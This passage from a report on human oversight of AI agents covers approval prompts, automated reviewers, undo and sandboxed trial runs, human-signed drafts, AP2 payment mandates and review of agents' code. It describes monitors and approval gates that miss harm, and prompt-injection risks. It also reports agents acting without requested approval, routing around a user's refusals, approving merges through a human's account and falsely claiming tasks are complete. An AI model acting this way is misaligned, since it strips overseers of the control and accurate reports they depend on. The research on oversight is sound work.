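These results favour a separate reviewer whose only task is to judge, provided that it receives the relevant facts. A reviewer like Claude Code's, which doesn't receive tool results, would have no information about the pregnancy or the hot tub, but giving it those results would expose it to prompt injections. The shop could avoid some of this conflict by having ordinary software copy a few facts, such as the price and the delivery address, from the shop's records into the review.

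### What users can no longer see or change

Automated review can also make it hard to tell who approved an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial products in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask users for permission constantly or to rely on automated decisions that users could barely see or control.

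With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting on, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the researchers found a technical note marking the request as not needing approval. They couldn't stop Claude from creating drafts without asking unless they blocked the email tool completely. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, they couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it, and the session still had access if they reopened it later. Codex let users turn its automated reviewer on or off only for all tools at once.

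Twelve of the 21 research proposals reduce the work of writing rules, for instance by predicting what the user would allow, but only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others learn from the user's decisions but offer no way to undo what they have learned. If the shop's owner felt generous once and approved a voucher, such a system might keep giving out vouchers.

The products may have changed since June, and the researchers could observe their behaviour but not their code. A buyer can repeat the basic checks in an afternoon. The shop could require approval for emails and see whether the agent stops, then withdraw a permission and see whether an old session still has it. It should also check that the log records whether a person, a rule or a model approved each action.

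### Undoing an action, or trying it on a copy first

A company can approve actions more freely if it can reverse the results. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A company can also run an action on a copy and check the result before making it real.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built such a system for coding agents. The system saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network off, and lists what changed. A separate model compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves them, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason. In one test, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The command's wording didn't show the deletions, but the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked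 the command.

With this method, 6.7% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. When Wu and colleagues put their method inside Claude Code so that only the approval step differed, the rate was 10.0%. The advantage was much larger on tasks where a harmless-looking tool hid the damage (6.9% against 62.7%). They used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in auto mode, so the product as sold may perform differently.

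Leaving the agent to undo its own mistakes worked less well. In another system they tested, the agent saw a list of changes after each command and could reverse them, but 35.3% of the tasks with hidden damage still ended in harm. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, can't be reversed because their effects have left the computer. The shop can try a price change on a copy of its catalogue and notice that 400 lamps now cost $1, but it can't try a refund or an email that way because those also take effect outside the computer.

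In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 human comparisons of plans for repairing harm. People generally preferred fast plans that dealt with the specific problem over thorough ones, though their preferences varied with the situation and two people judging the same pair often disagreed. The researchers then trained a model on these choices to pick the best of several plans written by an agent. On 50 recovery tasks, the agent with this model scored 120 points higher than the agent alone on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that people would prefer its work about two thirds of the time.

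Their method assumes someone has already noticed the harm. If a shop's agent has been sending parcels to wrong addresses for a month, customers or staff have to spot the pattern before any plan can help. The shop can prepare by keeping backups, logging old values along with new ones, and deciding who may stop the agent.

### Actions to keep reviewing oneself

An automated reviewer can also lower the value of human review. In the earlier refund example, where 2% of refunds were wrong, a $1 review with a 13.6% catch rate paid for itself if a wrong refund cost more than about $370. Suppose an automated reviewer first stops 89% of the wrong refunds, so that about 0.2% of the remaining refunds are wrong. If employees catch 5% of these, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, a human review pays for itself only if a wrong refund costs more than about $9,000. Wrong refunds may be harder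 for a model to recognise than dangerous commands, so the shop would have to measure its own rates.

Routine clicks are therefore the easiest approvals to replace. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Human review and auto mode can be combined, because Claude Code applies "deny" and "ask" rules before the automated reviewer. The shop's developer could leave everyday commands to auto mode and add an "ask" rule for the command that changes the live payment database.

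## Leaving the last step to a person: drafts, payments and code changes

A company can also keep a person involved in a high-stakes action by having an employee take the last step. The employee can change the action before carrying it out in their own name, rather than only approving a request.

People might check more carefully when they complete the last step themselves, since they have to open the work and will be answerable for it. But if the agent has filled in everything, that step may be a single click, and they then have little more reason to read the work than they would at an approval gate.

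### Taking over, changing the details and signing

In a takeover, the person temporarily works in the agent's browser, as with Operator for passwords and card details. Magentic-UI, which Microsoft's researchers used in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, lets the user take over the live browser at any point.

The person may have been doing something else until then. Eight of the 12 participants in the first of those studies wanted to work on another task while the agent ran, and one found it hard to go back after missing a step. A buyer who takes over at the payment page should therefore check the cart itself rather than relying on the agent's log, which may be wrong, as it was for the food order in that study.

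The agent can also miss what the person did. Operator, for example, took no screenshots during a takeover, so it had none to review afterward. Before an agent resumes, the software should check whether the payment went through, or the agent may try to buy the same thing again.

Bedrock can hand the request to the company's own software, an option known as return of control. An employee can then change the details before the software carries out the action. The software has to send the result back to the agent. Otherwise, if the employee has lowered an $80 refund, the agent may still quote $80 when it writes to the customer.

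A person can also sign a document that the agent wrote. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a large industrial company where an agent drafts documents about software design. The agent can only propose a document. Reviewers check that it names the right systems, judge the reasons for each decision, add references the agent can't access, and sign an approval table. The agent must mark gaps instead of filling them with plausible text, so reviewers know where their knowledge is most needed.

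The new documents averaged 89% for quality, compared with 58% for the old ones, though new templates explain part of the gain. The scores did not measure whether the design was sound. Klatt and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners, of whom 11 rejected agent output that no person had reviewed and one warned that polished documents may tempt reviewers to skip checking them.

Review before signing can work well. Doctors increasingly sign notes that software has drafted from a consultation, and *For the record*, a review of this technology, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that cardiologists caught a draft that advised continuing chemotherapy, an error that was easy to spot in a heart clinic's notes. Omissions, such as a missing allergy, are harder to find because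 the reader has to notice what is absent.

### Doctors and AI-drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied this at a large Dutch hospital. GPT-4 wrote each draft from the patient's message and parts of their medical record. The doctor saw the message and the draft, then chose whether to start from the draft or a blank reply. The software didn't let anyone send the draft immediately.

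In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation that tested whether doctors find the errors in such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* agree on the main results. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error:

- a mistake in the name of a medicine
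- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

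These figures also imply that some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. If at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft without correcting the error.

The doctors' catch rate of about one third is well above the 13.6% for dangerous commands, perhaps partly because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have done better writing from scratch or worse with an "approve" button. In a real clinic, they might also know the patient.

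Draft replies to patients may be weakest where doctors are least likely to notice. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that language models struggle particularly with asking patients for more information. A reply can look good even when it leaves out a question it should have asked.

A draft can include a statement that someone has checked it before anyone has. A sample draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* already ended with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. A hospital should have its software add such a line only when the doctor sends the reply, and the line should mention editing only if the doctor changed the draft.

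### Whether drafts save doctors time

The Dutch study covered 919 replies by 100 doctors in 2024. The doctors started from the draft 58% of the time, but only about a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. The table compares those replies with the ones doctors wrote from scratch.

| Median | Blank reply | Reply based on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
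| Time writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total time | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of the reply | 34 words | 54 words |

The doctors spent less time writing but more time reading, so the total hardly changed. Patients got longer replies, which may or may not be an improvement. When doctors started from a draft but discarded most of it, the median time was 171 seconds. The doctors chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the two columns may have differed in difficulty.

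The extra 19 seconds of reading left little time to compare the draft with the patient's record. The typical draft was about 50 words long, and most people take 10 to 15 seconds just to read that many.

A larger American study found a small time saving. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes more than 55,000 patient messages from 2023 and 2024. When staff saw a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. Their median response time was 331 seconds when they used the draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, but the time they spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent savings in other pilots.

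These trials used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may write drafts that need fewer edits, which would save doctors typing but might also give them less reason to read closely.

A clinic that hopes to save time is therefore in an awkward position, because most of the remaining savings would have to come from reading time. It can use drafts only for simple matters such as appointments, and have doctors write their own replies about new symptoms. Some selection seems sensible given the Dutch results, in which neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists only 21%.

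### How a signed mandate records a purchase

Some of the shop's customers may use agents too, for example to buy a brass lamp. Payment systems normally assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, so if an agent clicks instead, neither the shop nor the card company can tell what the customer agreed to.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of Google's system for such purchases, deals with this through mandates, which are digital records of what the buyer authorised. Each mandate has a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these particular items, and the payment mandate shows payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

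If the buyer is present, a purchase works roughly like this:

1. The shop signs a checkout that lists the lamp, the price and the delivery charge, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in the buyer's banking app. Ordinary software must run this screen, not a language model.
3. The buyer sees the final purchase and signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the buyer's payment details verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential to the agent. If a card network takes part, it must verify the mandate too.
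5. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed, then takes the payment. The agent and the payment companies receive signed receipts.

If the agent swaps the $80 lamp for an $800 one after step 3, the new checkout does not match the mandate, and the shop must refuse it.

A buyer who won't be there for the purchase signs limits in advance, for example a brass lamp for up to $100. These limits are tied to the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a lamp, it signs that specific purchase and presents both the signed purchase and the buyer's signed limits.

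| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer signs | The exact purchase | Limits on a future purchase |
| Who signs the final purchase | The buyer | The agent |
| What the other companies check | That the purchase is the one the buyer signed | That the purchase is within the buyer's limits |

Many descriptions still use older names. PayPal, for example, calls the record of an exact purchase a "cart mandate" and the record of limits set in advance an "intent mandate".

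A person makes the last decision only in the first column, and even there the agent finishes the purchase after the buyer signs, much as it would after an approval. For the buyer to finish the purchase instead, the agent can fill the cart and the buyer can pay the shop directly through an ordinary checkout. According to AP2, this can often replace the mandate process when the buyer is present.

The mandates control what happens after the customer signs much better than what happens before. The agent writes them, based on what it infers the customer wants. If the customer needed a lamp that is safe in a bathroom and the agent wrote only "brass lamp, up to $100", an unsuitable lamp would pass every check, and the signed mandate would be evidence against the customer. The mandates and receipts can show what each party agreed to, but AP2 leaves it to others to decide who bears the loss.

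One of the safeguards also depends on the agent obeying a rule. AP2 forbids an agent to present the same limits again unless the first attempt was rejected, to stop it from using them for several purchases. Because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, a payment company would be wise to keep its own list of limits that an agent has already used.

Signing probably doesn't make buyers read more. Signing a mandate on a phone probably takes about as much thought as approving a request that shows the exact details, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often approved unsafe requests of that kind. The shop and the payment companies can rely on a mandate to catch a purchase that differs from what the buyer signed, but the buyer may have missed a mistake in the mandate itself.

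### Who reads an agent's code

More programmers have had to finish agents' work than people in any other occupation. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. Automated tests run, other people or AI reviewers may comment, and somebody asks for changes or approves. Merging the pull request then adds the changes to the project. In many projects, the person who merges it can edit the code first.

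Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had only AI reviewers. At least one person reviewed about 16% of the pull requests.

Projects differ greatly in how much they review anything, so this may not reflect neglect of agents' work in particular. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's work. The remaining comments included many short ones such as "thanks", so a recorded human review may not mean that anyone read the code.

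Later figures suggest that people have become more careful about what they merge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for people's work. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for people's pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

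Individual reviewers seem to become more lenient toward agents' code as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code. Over time, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also with 400 repeat reviewers, found a smaller, gradual rise in the approval rate, from 30.5% to 36.6%, and no change in four measures of how reviewers worded their comments. Some reviewers may simply have learned which of an agent's changes are safe to accept.

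These results are compatible, since more projects may now require a person to review agents' work while each reviewer checks it a little less closely over the months.

Developers often change an agent's work before they accept it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research in which most of Claude Code's pull requests were merged, nearly half of them only after a person had revised them. Revising the code is better evidence of involvement than clicking "approve". But the paper also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which acceptance was a poor guide to the code's later quality. As with the doctors' edits, a revision shows that someone worked on the code, but not that they found the important problem.

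Developers disagree about how much of an agent's code a reviewer should read. O'Reilly reports that engineers are expected to understand every line an agent writes, at least "for now". Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* has AI reviewers go through every change while people judge its purpose and risk. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's own AI reviewer raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, and that a person still decides whether to approve them. The extra comments give that person more information, but a reviewer who reads only the comments will miss whatever the AI missed.

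### Approvals that nobody can trace to a person

An approval in a developer's name may not have come from the developer. A London start-up that analyses credit documents required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main version of its software. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), its technical lead, Adam Manji, examined the company's records of 263 merges made after the rule took full effect. All of them had a valid approval, but for 71 (27%) the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

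Manji had set the agents up to work this way. An agent reviewed a colleague's code, checked that the tests had passed and approved the change through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which was which, and GitHub showed both as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. The company wanted to use these approvals as evidence in a security audit. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached customers' software.

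At least one of the two other engineers put more human judgement into approvals. This engineer used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post the review. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

The engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. The engineer wrote the condition in the review text, but GitHub recorded a plain approval, and the changes were merged without the fix. In the shop, if an employee approves a refund and adds "only once the lamp is back", software that registers only the button press would issue the refund without waiting for the lamp. Such conditions belong in a refusal or a request for changes, because either one stops the action.

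This is one small company, and Manji designed the process they studied, but the same arrangement could easily arise wherever an agent works under an employee's login. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting an approval only if it comes from a person's account that agents can't access. Bengio and colleagues' list of principles for managing agents also includes traceable identity. At the shop, an agent that fills in refund forms should therefore never be logged in as the employee who submits them. Otherwise the agent can submit them too, and the log will show the employee's name.

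### Making the last step a check

Manji's two engineers agreed that their reviews had been useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real financial data or extreme values, but that reading the change on its own had added little. One of them found a test that failed in three of five runs although the automatic check had passed.

The shop can design the last step so that employees have to look outside the draft. The agent can leave the refund amount blank and link to the order. The employee enters the amount from the order, and the software holds the payment if that amount differs from the agent's figure. For an $800 refund caused by a prompt injection to go through, an employee would have to type $800 while looking at an $80 order. A clinic could ask the doctor to record how urgent a message is before the draft appears, so that a reassuring draft can't influence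 that judgement.

This uses up some of the time the agent saves, and employees may still copy the figure from elsewhere on the screen. The shop should use it only where a mistake is expensive, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. It should also plant a few errors to see whether employees catch more of them this way than when the agent fills in the form.

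## How staff respond to approving and finishing agents' work

A shop's employees may stop doing even a carefully designed check. They may turn approval off, approve actions without reading them, or let the agent run and look at the result later. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who have worked with agents the longest, so it is only a rough guide to other jobs.

### From approving actions to interrupting the agent

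Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users still had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A newcomer who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned approval off has to step in when the work goes wrong.

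That is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn approval off from the start.

The reasons for stopping are better evidence about safety than the rates are. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and these were the most common reasons.

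| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
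| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Most of these interruptions steer the work. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't separate those out. A high interruption rate is therefore evidence that people are watching, but little evidence of what share of harmful actions they catch. People also interrupt an agent only after it has started, which was too late to save some of Summer Yue's emails.

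Anthropic also examined 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications too, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data. In the checks they could make, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

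The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in the sample. This is a share of actions rather than jobs. If an agent edits a file 199 times and then emails a customer, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, but the job still ended with one that nobody could undo. Nearly half of the actions in the sample came from software engineering, so a refund agent that writes to customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

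### What developers say about approval requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, answered questions about how they respond and could give more than one answer.

| What they said | Share of the 107 |
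|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| I would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

People probably overstate their care, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have grown less careful is higher than reported. They also recruited through their own contacts and social media, which tends to attract people with strong views. Even so, fewer than half say they read requests carefully, which makes the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers less surprising.

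Interviewees repeatedly mentioned time pressure. One developer said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of what the agent produced and only tested whether it worked. People pay more attention when a request looks risky. About three quarters of the 107 people check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% do so when they didn't expect the request.

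People were also confident, perhaps overly so, that they understood what their agents do. Of all 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood it, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. In the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

The limits that people call absolute are the most useful finding for a company. If 61.7% of developers would never let an agent read sensitive data, the company can block that access in software instead of relying on each developer to notice the request. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had complied with the refusals. Developers seem to want firmer limits, since 56.1% asked for finer control over what agents can do and 57.9% for a lasting record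 of what agents did. One wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch them all the time.

### How much involvement workers want in other jobs

The broadest survey of other occupations is Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,500 American workers and 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs, on a five-level scale. At the first level the agent handles the task alone, at the third the agent and the person are equal partners, and at the fifth the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks by what they thought was feasible.

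Equal partnership was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation whose most common answer was the fifth level. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary in 47.5% of tasks, the same amount in 26.9%, and less in about a quarter. Workers leaned towards full automation for 46.1% of tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%.

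In their main question, Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a high rating may mean that the worker wants to keep the task, or only that the worker expects the AI to get it wrong. Among the 28.0% who voiced fears or other negative views, the most common concern was lack of trust in the AI's accuracy. The researchers collected the answers between January and May 2025, when agents failed far more often than they do now, so some of the wish for involvement may have faded since. A shop also can't tell from an "equal partnership" rating whether employees would rather approve refunds, edit them or issue them.

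In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults using scenarios from nine areas of life. People were less willing to automate professional work than travel or messages. Many said in their own words that they would let the AI do much of a task as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say. Those conditions describe both approval and completion by a person, although participants were imagining most of these situations rather than supervising an agent.

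Workers may also object to the part of the job that remains. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks and used patents to estimate which ones AI is likely to affect. Workers associated the tasks AI is more likely to affect with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the others with relationships and in-person contact. An employee who liked finding the right words for an upset customer may not enjoy checking an agent's words instead. The shop could ask its staff which part of a task they would miss before it decides which parts the agent does.

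### Why a small adjustment wins acceptance

People can be easy to satisfy once they have some say. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) examines why people reject algorithms that forecast better than they do. Participants earned a bonus for accurately predicting how real high school students had ranked on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

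In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much people could change the forecasts.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
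| Up to 10 points | 71% |

How much people were allowed to adjust the forecasts hardly mattered, and they didn't use all the freedom they had. Those who could move a forecast by 10 points moved it by 5 on average. People who could adjust the forecasts also predicted better than those who couldn't, because more of them relied on the model. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model.

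Dietvorst and colleagues were trying to get people to use a good algorithm, and a shop whose employees ignore a reliable agent could try the same approach by letting them edit its replies. But being able to make small adjustments would presumably make employees more willing to accept an unreliable agent too, and those adjustments may be useless against serious errors. For example, an employee who can change a refund by only up to $10 can't stop an $800 refund for an $80 lamp.

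Correcting a system can also lower people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people check software that marked objects in photographs. Some only said whether it was right, and others also fixed the boxes it drew. Those who fixed the boxes trusted the software less and thought it less accurate, though its accuracy was the same for everyone. Telling people that it was learning from their corrections made no difference.

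The effect disappeared when Honeycutt and colleagues replaced the boxes with the question of which words best identified a text's topic, which is a matter of opinion. This may explain much of the conflict with the forecasting experiments. In the first two of those, people chose the model before they had seen it make a mistake, whereas people fixing boxes saw one mistake after another. The shop's employees might likewise come to distrust an agent whose refund amounts they keep correcting, but not one whose tone they adjust to their taste. Some distrust could be useful in a reviewer, although these experiments measured what people thought of the software, not how many errors they caught.

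### Feeling in control and being in control

If people accept a 2-point adjustment as readily as a 10-point one, their sense of control is a poor measure of how much control they have. Yan's participants likewise felt about equally in control whether they blocked 40% or 60% of the agent's overreach.

Satisfaction is no better as a substitute for measuring perceived control, because an employee can be happy with an agent's work and still feel unable to direct it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, whose average satisfaction was 4.22 and average perceived control only 3.33 on the same scale. The correlation between the two was 0.32, so differences in one account for about a tenth of the differences in the other.

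A feeling of control may make people less careful. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues in which some participants could decide which of their survey answers the researchers would publish. That control led them to reveal more sensitive information. Similarly, an employee who knows they will be asked to approve every email before it goes out might let the agent read more customer records than it needs. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents, but it is a reason for the shop to measure what an approval step stops before counting it as protection.

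A manager who wants to know how much control staff really have therefore has to test it, for example by lowering a refund and checking what the customer receives. Asking staff shows only how much control they feel they have, but it is still worthwhile because people who feel powerless may leave.

### The work of supervising agents

Many developers say that agents save them work but are hard to supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half of the 203 reported this saving but also found five or more kinds of supervision work very or extremely demanding. Developers most often said this about understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Supervision is also harder when agents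 declare a task finished while parts of it are missing or broken, which 41% said they often saw.

The reported savings deserve some caution. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down while the developers believed they were working faster. Agents have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how long they spend checking. Approval logs also miss some of that time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin supervising when they configure an agent and plan its work, long before it asks for anything.

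Removing approvals can leave staff with more to review later. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted Claude Code's automatic review, the employees who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Those employees may have been more productive anyway, but someone still has to review the extra code or decide to leave it unreviewed.

Heavy supervision also seems to tire people outside programming. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than they could cope with. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro gives rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software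 development and about 9% among managers.

Particle News reports that people who did a lot of overseeing had 12% more mental fatigue than those who did little, and that people with "brain fry" made 39% more major errors. If so, tired reviewers may be making mistakes of their own as well as missing the agent's. But a single survey can't separate cause from effect. Jobs with a lot of oversight may be more tiring for other reasons, and people who are already tired may blame their newest tool.

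Some developers respond by having more agents do the supervision. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer used agents to detect when other agents were stuck. Others had one agent review another's code and send it back until the reviewer found no more problems, then checked the result themselves. One reason they gave was that "agents and humans catch different types of errors". That may be true of code, where a person may know what the customer needs, but in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people caught almost nothing that the automated reviewer had missed. A company that adds a person after an automated check should find out which errors that person catches.

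### Blame for decisions the system made

Employees who finish an AI system's work often have to explain its decisions too. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 people who worked with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The bank staff had the hardest position. A system approved or refused each loan, and they told the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Some staff saw applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical crisis or a natural disaster, but had little means of giving the system this information.

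These workers risk becoming what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The shop would put its staff in the same position if they answered calls about refunds the agent had refused. To avoid that, the shop has to give them the reason for each refusal and the power to reverse it.

Blame can also bias the decision itself. In some of the workplaces that Lee and colleagues studied, staff had to explain departing from the system's recommendation but not following it. A recruiting director said that once the AI's recommendation appears, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An approval gate has the same bias if approving takes one click but refusing opens a box for a reason. An employee with forty requests waiting can then save time and avoid the risk of an argument by approving. The shop could also request a short reason for a random sample of approvals, or make reasons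 optional for both approvals and refusals.

The doctors in the study had less trouble with this, because questioning the AI's suggestions was a normal part of their job and the final decision was clearly theirs. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common either situation is. Also, most of these systems made recommendations or decisions within a fixed process rather than using tools as an agent does. But the contrast suggests that staff will refuse more freely if their manager treats refusals as ordinary work.

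### Learning the job while an agent does it

Reviewers also need to know what a correct result looks like, and they may not learn that by approving agents' work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students who used coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which office workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Beginners did much worse than advanced programmers in the test with hidden defects, so a company that lets agents do all the beginners' work may later run short of people who can check the agents' work.

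Some of the learning that staff lose came from talking to other people. Lee and colleagues spoke to a worker at a chain that had introduced automated scheduling. The worker missed talking to managers and coworkers, who used to explain assignments and make exceptions. One doctor found AI tools too opaque to learn from as a trainee, and began using them only after developing judgement in other ways.

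The evidence that people fail to learn a skill is much stronger than the evidence that they lose one they already have. None of these studies followed experienced employees for years while an agent did their work. As a simple precaution, the shop can still have new employees handle some complaints from start to finish before they approve the agent's refunds, and have everyone handle a few each month. It can then plant errors to check whether employees who have handled complaints themselves catch more than colleagues who have only clicked "approve".

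## How customers respond to agents with and without human approval

Some customers use their own agent, for example to buy a lamp, and can decide how often it must ask for their approval. Others write to a shop about a cracked lamp and get a reply from the shop's agent. If anyone approves that agent's actions, it is an employee the customer never meets. Customers may value their own approval and an employee's approval quite differently.

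### Surveys about letting an agent pay

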